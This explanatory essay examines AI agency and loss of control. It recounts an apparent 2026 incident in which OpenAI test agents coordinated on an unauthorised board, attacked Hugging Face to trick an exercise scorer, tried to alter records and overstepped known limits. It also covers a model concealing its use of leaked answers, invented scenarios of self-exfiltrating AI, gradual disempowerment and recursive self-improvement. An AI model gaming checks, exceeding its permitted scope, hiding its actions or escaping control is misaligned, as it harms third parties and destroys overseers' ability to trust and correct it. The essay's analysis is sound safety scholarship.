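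### Two tests for agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the more generous test in the 1970s. He pointed out that people can predict a chess computer in three ways. They can use the laws of physics to calculate what its circuits will do, which is hopeless in practice. They can study its program, which takes a long time. Or they can assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and ask what a good player would do. Dennett called the last method the *intentional stance*. In his view, any system whose behaviour this method reliably predicts has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

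A fire fails this test, because a crew who assumed that it wanted to reach a town would wrongly expect it to go round a firebreak. Assuming that a thermostat wants the room at 20°C gives correct predictions, but so does knowing that its switch closes below 20°C. Assuming that the chess computer has goals lets people predict moves that they could hardly predict in any other way.

Ned Block raised the best-known objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and only looks up the next one. People would predict its behavior well by treating it as an intelligent speaker. No one could build a list that long, but the example shows that predicting a system well in this way doesn't guarantee that it has anything like a goal.

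A stricter test is therefore whether the system internally represents a goal and uses that representation to choose what to do. Some philosophers also require that the goal be the system's own. Boudry argues that AI systems pursue objectives that people programmed and have no stake in continuing to exist, while evolved animals have goals that carry over from one situation to the next and include staying alive.

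Dennett's test may be enough for someone who only needs to predict what a system will do next. But predictions that were right in every trial can fail in a new situation, and the system's internal workings may be the only clue to when that will happen.

David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, argues that autonomy comes in degrees. He imagines four AI systems in 2028:

1. A financial firm tells a model to trade with a fixed sum of money. The model makes a modest profit, partly by illegally trading ahead of the firm's own customers, and the people who review its trades don't notice.
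2. A group that wants to blackmail a government tells a model to prepare a plan and present it before acting. The model plans a kidnapping and has a stranger abducted to check that the plan would work. The group decides the plan is too risky, shuts the model down and erases its records, without knowing about the stranger.
3. Testers ask a model to build an autonomous version of itself. It copies itself out of the laboratory, infers from what people have written about autonomous AI that it must be malevolent, and starts to hide and gather resources.
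4. Developers tell a system to be self-aware and choose its own goals. It chooses to make money and improve itself, and ends up controlling almost all the capital on Earth.

Each of these systems follows its instructions, so Manheim concludes that following instructions can't be the difference between a tool and an agent. He adds that a less agentic system isn't necessarily less dangerous. The cases are invented, so they can't show what is likely, but the second shows that a working off switch doesn't guarantee control, because the stranger stays locked in a rented room even after the group uses it.

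### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. It meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack ran from about July 10 to July 13. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told the police about the attack before it knew the source. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation. OpenAI then let three investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study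 about 1,300 transcripts. An account by one of the three, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. The reason agents most often gave for joining the attack was to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

### Did the agents have aims that nobody gave them?

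WTOP News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) described an AI system that broke free and acted on its own to hack a company. The blogger Scott Alexander defended a more careful version of this view in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before METR published its findings. He accepts that in some sense the agents only did what OpenAI told them, since OpenAI asked for solutions and presumably never told them not to break into other companies. But he says misalignment was always going to work like that, because the paperclip machine also follows its instructions.

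Alexander's explanation is that companies now train models on long tasks, such as coding and hacking, and reward success. A model trained this way comes to pursue success at three levels. It tries to finish its current task, repeats the kinds of action that helped in the past, and tries to gain abilities that would help with many tasks. His example of the second level is GPT-5.1, which silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 in about 5% of unrelated conversations, apparently because training had somehow rewarded calculator use.

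METR's findings support much of this. Within four hours, agents had found a general way to cheat that gave them answers to the exercises. If they had only wanted answers, they could have stopped there. They carried on for days because they expected the scorer to fail anyone who had clearly cheated, though Greenblatt says they were mistaken. Someone who knew about this belief and assumed that the agents wanted to pass could have predicted a lot of what they did next. A reader commenting on Newport's essay uses this point to defend the intentional stance, and suggests that the agents wouldn't have done much of it without that belief.

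Researchers could test that prediction by telling the agents that any way of reaching an answer would count. If the agents still made the same effort, a wish to pass would no longer explain their behaviour. The experiment would be hard to run now, because OpenAI deactivated the main model after the incident and restricted research access to it.

Some agents recruited others to end their own runs early so that the group could learn how the scorer reacted. This is some evidence against Alexander's theory, because an agent that gives up its own attempt isn't pursuing its own success, although some of the recruits already believed that the scorer would disqualify them. OpenAI had also trained the model to collaborate with other agents, so the recruits may have been repeating behavior that training had rewarded. That would fit Alexander's second level, but a theory that can explain both succeeding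 and giving up is hard to disprove.

By Boudry's standard, an agent that volunteers to end its own run looks even less like an animal with its own goals. But the standard may be too strict. A worker honeybee dies when it stings a person, and it is as much a product of evolution as an animal that runs away.

Newport doubts the evidence itself. METR inferred the agents' reasons from the text the model writes before it acts, and studies have found that such text can be a plausible story unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Models have also been trained on a lot of science fiction about AI, and tend to imitate it when a prompt mentions that they are AI. These are good reasons not to take the transcripts at face value. But the agents' actions are consistent with the reasons they wrote. They built ways to probe the scorer and tried to alter records of what they had done, which would be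 strange unless they were trying to get past a check.

Alexander also cites a case that comes closer to the stricter test. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test while Anthropic was using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The tool's output indicated that the model was working out how to hide what it had done. This evidence concerns a different model, and the translation may be inaccurate, but the evidence doesn't depend on what the model wrote down.

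The more sensational accounts, such as podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of "secret AI civilizations" and a conspiracy, go well beyond the evidence. Greenblatt reports that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and aimed most of their trickery at the scorer. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent only six days at OpenAI for the full report, and nearly all their data came from a single week.

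If Alexander is right, developers need to find out what drove each incident and change what training rewards. According to The Decoder, METR has asked for inquiries into agents' "motives" and how training and deployment produced them. The people who chose the training are still to blame for what the agents do.

### Did the software only do what it was told?

Deven Desai, who teaches law and ethics at Georgia Tech, says that only humans go rogue. In Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026), he argues that people who don't specify what software may not do shouldn't be surprised when it tries every option that serves its objective. The cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward similarly says in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026) that OpenAI's agent did what the company asked by cheating. Philip Torr of Oxford, quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI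 admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, compares AI to a genie whose owner has to word each wish exactly.

Desai and Alexander disagree less than it seems. Both describe a program that pursues an objective by means its makers didn't intend, and much of their disagreement is about whether to call that "going rogue". Their substantive disagreement is about the remedy. If the trouble came from missing limits, clear limits should have prevented it.

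The evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks, and some agents recognised this. In a message METR published, one agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and others were doing it. Desai could reply that such a limit does little if nothing enforces it, and OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards for the test.

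Developers also can't write down every limit in advance. CSIRO's *AI Alignment* describes an agent that made gym bookings for its user. When the user asked the agent to move them up a waiting list, it cancelled somebody else's reservation. A developer can forbid that once it has happened, but few would have thought to do so beforehand.

Newport puts more weight on unpredictability. He compares a long chain of prompts to the game of telephone, in which a whispered message gets garbled as it passes between players. The comparison suggests that agents left alone for long enough will drift away from their goal. The agents at Hugging Face departed from what OpenAI wanted, but they worked on related projects for days, which looks more like persistence than drift. Newport also at first explained the "swarm" as a program dividing up its own work, but added a correction when METR's report implied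 that OpenAI had run many hundreds of separate programs.

He proposes that companies stop running such systems unattended, and that regulators hold the companies strictly liable for any damage. For security research, he would have a person work with the model interactively. That would probably have prevented the attack, but companies would lose much of what they want from agents, which is work that continues unattended.

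### Does the word "rogue" hide an engineering failure?

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the debate about machines is a distraction. In interview remarks published by the AI Now Institute, where she works, she said that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. In her view, talk of autonomy and intent lets OpenAI escape responsibility and makes its models look unstoppable. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote in September that the blame "lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". The complaint is older than the incident. Malik (2023) credits the social scientist Rumman Chowdhury with the term "moral outsourcing" for blaming machines for human decisions.

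Eryk Salvaggio makes the complaint more specific in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests. He says OpenAI turned off the models' safety mechanisms, left them a route to the internet and set them tasks they couldn't solve or abandon. The 898 exercises included 198 that no model had ever solved. These were 22% of the exercises but 93% of those the agents discussed. OpenAI could have left the unsolved exercises out, and the figures suggest this would have removed much of the pressure to cheat.

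*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) assembles a 64-day timeline of the incident from public accounts.

| Date | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, but did not shut anything down |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test could continue |
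| July 5–7 | Another alert revealed that agents had compromised an internal system; OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the tests |
| July 10–13 | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved |
| July 23 | It shut down the research models |
| July 25 | It stopped training and running them |
| July 29 | It found one last version still running |

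This is strong evidence of a management failure, since staff had three chances to stop the tests before the attack, the last only days before it. It is weaker evidence for Khlaaf's claim that basic good practice would have been enough. An attack on a company that had followed good practice would count against that claim, but so far there isn't a clear example. Desai notes that Anthropic's agents have broken into four companies' systems and Google's into three. Perhaps all three developers were careless, or perhaps capable agents are harder to contain than Khlaaf suggests. METR can't settle which, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well the safeguards worked.

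According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, so it hasn't put all the blame on its models. Still, a Cornell computer scientist pointed out to WTOP News that a company preparing to sell shares may not mind if people think its product is frighteningly capable.

A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an inquiry that starts from the model's behaviour may help the company defend itself. That is a danger in a lawsuit, but engineers still have to understand why a model behaved as it did, or they won't know which test will go wrong next. Aviation handles this by separating the investigation of a crash's causes from the court cases that decide who pays.

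### Would a system without agency have been as dangerous?

The technology writer Azeem Azhar titled a September 2026 essay *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*. Brookings also sees the danger in machines that do exactly what people ask, at scale. If "mind" means consciousness, they are right, for the reasons Searle's critics gave. It is less clear that the agents could have done the same damage without agency.

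Sheer numbers explain part of what happened. Salvaggio points out that 1,200 agents are really one model run 1,200 times, so a single flaw gets 1,200 chances to show itself. Suppose each run independently had a 1 in 500 chance of trying something outside its limits. The chance of at least one attempt would be

1 − (499/500)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91

or about 91%. That takes no cunning at all, just as one ember among thousands can land in dry grass.

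But unlike embers, the agents could tell one another where to go. On July 8 one agent posted a message on a new board, and within a few hours more than 50 had joined in. Computer worms spread faster than that, but these agents developed new methods as they went along, whereas the Morris worm had only the methods its author gave it.

A direct test would be to give an ordinary automated scanning program the same access and time. If it got as far as the agents did, their agency made no difference to how far they got. The program seems unlikely to match them, since the agents adjusted their plans to what they believed about the scorer. If agency means goal-directed behaviour guided by plans and a model of the world, the agents appear to have had it for as long as the task lasted. Whether the goals were their own in Boudry's sense is still open, but the answer wouldn't have made the agents easier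 to stop.

### Negligence and loss of control

The dispute over "rogue" agents runs together two questions: whether people lost control, and whether it was the machine's doing.

On the first, OpenAI did lose control of its agents, though only for a time and with limited damage. Stix and colleagues would probably call it a deviation, the mildest of their three degrees. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone was unable to control the agents, and OpenAI could have ended the tests on any day after May 26. But an off switch only helps people who know that they need to use it, as Wiener said of the bottle factory. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face until a week after the attack had ended, and it then needed nine days to find the last running version. If the message board took three hours to grow from one agent to 50, the number of users doubled about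 every half hour, while OpenAI's responses took days.

The second question has no bearing on whether OpenAI was careless. Suppose a man hears his dog, which has bitten people before, digging under the fence, and he goes back to sleep. If the dog gets out and bites a neighbour, the dog did it, but the owner lost control of it and was negligent. The owners of T2 Laboratories also lost control after ignoring warnings, and their reactor had no aims. Khlaaf and Alexander can therefore both be right about Hugging Face.

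Courts don't need to settle whether the agents had aims either. To prove negligence, a claimant has to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and the alerts in June and July matter more to that question than anything an agent wrote. Under strict liability, which Newport wants, taking reasonable care would not be a defence. Common law has long held keepers of wild animals strictly liable, regardless of what the animal intended.

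The agents' aims matter much more to the people who have to prevent the next incident. A single patch was enough against Slammer. OpenAI made its partial fixes on July 5 and 6 and resumed the tests on July 7, and the new message board appeared the next day. A more complete fix might have held, but an agent that is still trying to pass the test has a reason to look for a way around it too.

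## Could AI slip from human control without any AI seeking to escape it?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did something OpenAI had not meant them to do, but people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. In this passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. They could hand over so many decisions that they couldn't take them back, and companies and governments might do this because their rivals were doing it. AI might also take over the research that produces better AI, making progress too fast for people to oversee.

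### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told several stories about competition ending in disaster in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In one of them, banks and governments try to adapt:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that lets software plan and use ordinary language. Technology companies turn it into assistants for managers, who find that the software can manage their staff directly.
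2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so nearly all of them automate.
3. Highly automated companies in construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with one another. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their workers and need nothing from companies outside their network, which Critch calls the production web.
4. Goods become cheap and plentiful. Some banks automate to keep up with the payments. Governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose importance.
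5. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down. So many others depend on it by then that this would mean civil war. Competition law doesn't help either, because it asks whether consumers are worse off, and prices are low.
6. The companies' software pursues objectives that came out of its training and that nobody fully understands. These turn out not to include keeping people alive, and the companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

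In another version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers, but the ending is the same. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group.

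In the production web, competition keeps the process going. If a bank refuses to automate, an automated bank takes its customers. Closing or reforming a single company therefore changes little. Critch recommends both designing individual AI systems to strongly avoid harming people and reducing the competitive pressure.

The story is fiction, so it can't show how likely any of this is. Its last step also depends on AI systems having objectives that nobody intended, which is the usual worry about misaligned AI, but the first five steps don't. Even if the software faithfully served each company's shareholders, companies would have the same reasons to automate, and people would have the same trouble reversing the automation.

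### When institutions stop depending on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people, however imperfectly, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and boycotting. It gives more weight to a less visible reason: none of these systems has ever been able to run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

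In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and about 70% is consumer spending. Companies need workers and have to pay them, and what those workers buy helps determine what is worth producing. If AI does most of the work more cheaply, wages fall and so does that influence. People might still live well on dividends or government payments while having steadily less say in what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

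Ideas have also needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to lose them, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, ideas could spread without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The character passed between AI systems, but people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney interesting.

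States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes have less need to listen to their citizens, and AI could put many more governments in that position. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, but AI could replace the police and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

The comparison with oil states suggests only a tendency. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that people build while a state still depends on its citizens can apparently survive a large income from sources other than taxes. But Norwegians still pay high taxes and staff their own government, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if a state needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their work.

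### Why the checks may fail together

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that it would be enough for people to use one institution to correct another, for example by using their votes to protect their incomes.

Institutions can influence one another in ways that harm people as well as help them. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to sway lawmakers and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from automation could use their profits to sway lawmakers and public attitudes to automation.

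A remedy can also move the problem somewhere else. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Households can pay their bills again, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Similarly, a law against manipulative AI content protects people from companies but gives officials more power over what people read.

Finally, the same incentives affect every institution at once. Companies and armies both automate to keep up with their rivals, so a government that wants to slow automation in its economy may be speeding it up in its defence ministry.

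### An older worry about technology

The political theorist Langdon Winner examined a broader version of this fear in his 1977 book *Autonomous Technology*. He asked why people so often felt that technology was out of control, even though people had designed and built every part of it. In his account, which doesn't give machines a will, new technologies have side effects that nobody chose, and these accumulate until a society has drifted somewhere it never decided to go. Large systems also need particular conditions to work, and societies that rely on them rearrange themselves to provide those conditions. Cars, for example, need roads, fuel and repair shops.

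Winner also described *reverse adaptation*, in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. A school might buy a machine that marks multiple-choice tests and end up teaching only what such tests can measure. A company that adopts AI might likewise reorganise its work into decisions the software can handle and judge success by what the software can count. It would then find it hard to put people back in charge.

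Societies can still abandon a technology they have come to rely on. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, more than 20 years after its government first agreed with the industry to phase them out. At that pace, a decision to stop may take effect much too slowly to control a technology that changes every few months.

### Can people still refuse?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible, because people notice what is happening to them, interpret it, form movements and fight back. Borrowing from a history of military technology, he says that an invention opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. He thinks even the expectation of very powerful AI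 could cause social conflict that changes how AI develops.

There is already some opposition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by *The Economist* of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled because of local resistance in the first three months of 2026. But it also cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. So far this looks like Critch's walk to the restaurant, where a few people drop out and the group carries on. If opposition becomes an effective check, computing capacity should start growing more slowly.

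Countries have overcome this kind of competition before. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they have since almost entirely stopped using them. A manufacturer had little to gain from resisting once its rivals had to follow the same rules. AI would be a harder case, because only a few companies made the ozone-destroying chemicals, and substitutes existed.

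Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice what is happening, they may lose the means to act on it. A general strike can stop a country where people do nearly all the work, but not one where they do 5% of it. In the earlier comparison of growth and response, people's capacity to respond was fixed, but here the process also reduces it. Suppose a problem starts at size 100 and doubles every year, and people can handle it up to size 1,000. They have about three years and four months to act. If their capacity also halves every two years, they have less than two years and three months.

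Jedlička's objection is a good reason not to treat the slide as inevitable. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI could remove the economy's need for human workers, a danger mostly absent from other struggles over technology. Workers who opposed the power loom in the nineteenth century lost, but the economy still needed workers, and their descendants could use that to win higher wages and the vote. How much this difference matters depends on how quickly AI can replace people across whole economies, which neither side measures.

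### Would well-aligned AI warn people?

One might expect AI systems that really served their users to warn them if they were giving up too much control. A warning would help someone who hadn't understood the danger, but it would help less if everyone understood it and still had a reason to carry on.

Suppose two rival firms must each decide whether to keep people in charge of their main decisions. The table gives one firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars, and the other firm faces the same choice.

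| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps people in charge | 10 | 4 |
| Firm automates | 12 | 6 |

Each firm earns more by automating whatever its rival does. It earns 12 instead of 10 if the rival doesn't automate, and 6 instead of 4 if the rival does. Both firms therefore automate and earn 6 each, when they would have earned 10 each if neither had. An honest AI adviser would explain this to each firm, and each would still automate.

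Besides warning the firms, good advisers could help them negotiate an agreement and check that both were keeping to it, which might be much cheaper than relying on lawyers and inspectors. That would be an advantage over every earlier case of this kind. But if both firms earned 11 by automating, neither would want an agreement, even if their workers and customers were much worse off. An AI system that serves a firm well may not serve anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues similarly say that society can drift away from human interests while each AI system follows its instructions.

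People also have to act on a warning. At Knight Capital, for example, emails about an error didn't stop the faulty trading. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the related point that people can't always leave the challenges of rapid AI progress to future AI systems. People make some choices, such as what a company automates first, before any AI system is good enough to advise on them.

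### When AI does AI research

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic account of AI that improves AI. He reasoned that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be better than people at designing machines, among other things, so it could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, quotes Good's conclusion that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the usual name for this process.

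"Unquestionably" was too strong, because even if each machine could improve on the last, the improvements could get smaller as the easy ones run out. Cunningham and fellow economists work out the conditions under which the loop would speed up without extra staff or computer chips. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*.

Suppose AI researchers find a way to train equally good models with 10% less effort. They use the savings to build a more capable model, which speeds up their research. If the faster research eventually produces another gain of at least 10%, even though ideas get harder to find, the loop sustains itself. If it produces only 5%, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on. By the formula 1/(1 − *k*), with *k* = 0.5, the gains total about 20%, so even a loop that doesn't sustain itself can double the effect of the original discovery.

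Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calls this ratio a reproduction number, as in the study of epidemics. It is the research productivity that each gain in ability adds, divided by the productivity lost as further progress gets harder. The number works much like *k*, but while a fire goes out below 1, AI can keep improving because companies can go on hiring people and buying chips.

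Rapid progress is weak evidence that the loop has passed the threshold. In Burtsev's model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A loop can also pass the threshold before anyone notices, because the extra growth is small at first. It may then fall back below the threshold as good ideas run out.

The time needed to develop each new model limits how fast the loop can run. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and each improvement takes six months to reach the next model, its effect takes at least about ten months to double. If each improvement reaches the next model in one month, its effect could double in about seven weeks. So automating the slow parts of development, such as testing, could reduce the time people have to respond even if the reproduction number stayed the same.

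Several laboratories can also form a self-sustaining loop together even if none could alone. Suppose each gain at either of two rival laboratories leads to 0.6 of a further gain there and, because ideas and tools spread, 0.5 at the other. Each gain then leads to 1.1 further gains in total, which is enough to sustain the loop. An official who inspected the laboratories one at a time would miss it, because the 0.6 within each is well below 1.

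### Has the loop begun to sustain itself?

In an early estimate for Forethought in 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used historical data on how much research effort had improved the efficiency of AI software. They concluded that if AI did all the research, the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study as evidence that past software improvements were not enough to sustain acceleration by themselves. The two findings are compatible because Eth and Davidson were asking what would happen once AI replaced the researchers.

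In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the loop's strength and found it "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. So the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research productivity, an increase of about 15% per point.

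To estimate the actual gain, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit was probably close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, a gain of 4.5 points would make research about 1.5 times as productive, not twice.

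Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%. But the 9% figure is an average, and they say the gain per point has been rising. If all of the fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. So the estimate is fairly good evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining over the period as a whole, but weaker evidence about the past few months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

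They also collect several more direct measures of how much AI helps.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | Experienced programmers' speed with and without AI | AI slowed them down |
| METR, 2026 | Technical workers' own estimates of their gain | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Its engineers' own estimates of their gain | About 4 times |
| Anthropic, 2026 | How often its model made better research decisions than people | 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025 |
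| OpenAI, 2026 | Share of its research computing used to run AI that writes code | Up 100-fold in six months |

The trend is clearly upwards, but people are poor judges of their own speed. The programmers in METR's 2025 experiment thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. OpenAI's figure measures the company's use of AI rather than its gains from it, and a 100-fold rise is less impressive if the share was tiny initially. None of the five shows how much extra research a slightly better model makes possible, which is the most important input to the calculation.

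Two weeks after Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate, more than 20 researchers warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group relied partly on Anthropic's figures. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1% to 26%. The group also wrote that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI would be automating months-long research projects by mid-2028.

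These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much it speeds up the research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people put all their time into the rest, they would finish about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with much of the rest, so the real gain may be larger. Critics quoted by Scribner see the figures mainly as a sign that companies have automated coding.

According to Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, the group says that limited computing power, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent an explosion. They want governments to see more of what the companies are automating and to have ways of slowing it down. Their warning is mostly consistent with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, since a loop that is too weak for an explosion today could become strong enough later.

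### Why the acceleration might fade

AI may speed up only some parts of the research. Suppose developing a model takes 50 days of writing code and 50 days of experiments, done one after the other. If AI makes the coding a thousand times faster, the total falls from 100 days to just over 50, and making the coding even faster would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts" that stall until AI can also speed up the parts that limit the pace of the work.

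In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can clear the low branches quickly, but that is weak evidence of whether it can reach the high ones.

AI could also get much better at improving AI without getting much better at other work. Software can check immediately whether new code runs faster, but a company may need years to learn whether an investment was good. AI research might therefore accelerate while most of the economy changed slowly. That would give the institutions Kulveit and colleagues discuss more time, but it wouldn't help the people who have to keep the most advanced models under control.

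Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI capable of fully building its successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Faster development leaves less time to test each model before the next one arrives, though speed alone doesn't cause the loss of control. If a safety test takes three months, testers can keep up with a new model every six months, but if a new one appears every month, the company replaces each model before they finish testing it. Wiener worried about this gap between machines and people's understanding of them.

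### Where the agency lies

People have goals at every stage of both processes. Managers want profits, officials want growth and researchers want a better model, but none of them has to want people to lose control. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and attributes it to many agents rather than any single one.

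In the production web, people and software keep making new choices, whereas in the Spanish blackout people's goals had shaped the grid but played little part in its last half-minute. These separate choices also affect Carlsmith's argument that something has to plan its way past all the obstacles protecting humanity, because no single planner has to get past them all. A bank removes one by automating, and a company removes another by persuading a government to relax a rule. Each has its own reasons and may not know about the others.

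The competition between companies fits the definition of goal-directed behaviour, because it keeps tending towards more automation and continues by another route when one company refuses. But it has no plan and no model of the world, so it isn't an agent. Critch also advises against treating such processes as agents. Competition works more like the selection among Baym's bacteria. Companies that automate survive and others copy them, whether or not anyone understands where this is leading.

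In AI research, people still decide whether to train the next model. Stan reports that OpenAI has paused training of its most capable models, which shows that a company can interrupt the loop. But a company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to get ahead, so the pressure that drives automation elsewhere also discourages pausing here. A limit that applied to all the companies would remove much of the disadvantage of stopping. Since nobody is trying to bring about a loss of control, many of the companies might accept such a limit, whereas an AI system that was trying to escape could not be expected to.

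## How well do the physical analogies carry over to AI?

The reactor explosion at T2 Laboratories is enough to refute the claim that people can lose control only of agents, but it doesn't show that AI will run away. AI resembles a chemical reactor in some ways and a pocket calculator in others, so resemblance alone could support either alarm or calm. An analogy is useful when both things share the features that cause the outcome. Fires and epidemics, for example, have little in common physically, but both multiply, so similar arithmetic applies to them.

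The table compares AI with three other processes on features that affect whether people can stop them.

| Feature | Fission in a reactor | Wildfire | Computer worm | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable threshold | Yes, *k* = 1 | Partly, from fuel and weather | Roughly, once it is spreading | Not reliably |
| Known laws | Yes | Mostly, but wind and fuel are uncertain | Yes, once someone has read the code | Few; mostly trends |
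| Fuel that limits growth | Uranium | Vegetation | Vulnerable computers | Chips, electricity and money, all still growing |
| Built-in negative feedback | Depends on the design | Little until fuel runs short | Its traffic can clog the network | Research gets harder; how much is uncertain |
| Ability to copy itself | No; neutrons multiply inside one reactor | Yes, through embers | Yes | Possible, but large models need special hardware |
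| Adaptation to countermeasures | No | No | Only as its author planned | Yes, in some cases |
| Human dependence on keeping it running | Yes, for electricity | No | No | Growing |

Adaptation matters most because it determines how much people can learn from past success. If a firebreak has stopped ten fires, it will probably stop the next one in similar weather. Barrett and colleagues point out that traditional methods of finding hazards work well for systems that don't learn or develop new abilities. AI agents can change their approach within a single task. *Is AI getting out of control?* (Chua, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents had a shared message board again two days after they lost the first one. Companies also keep replacing their models, and a safeguard that held against one model may not hold against the next.

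Dependence can make people unwilling to stop a process even when they can. People don't rely on wildfires, but they do rely on nuclear reactors for electricity. Grid operators therefore keep enough reserve to cover the sudden loss of a large power plant, so a reactor can shut down without causing a blackout. A company that has dismissed the people who used to do an AI system's work has no such reserve. It could keep one by paying some staff to stay in practice, but a competitor that didn't would have lower costs.

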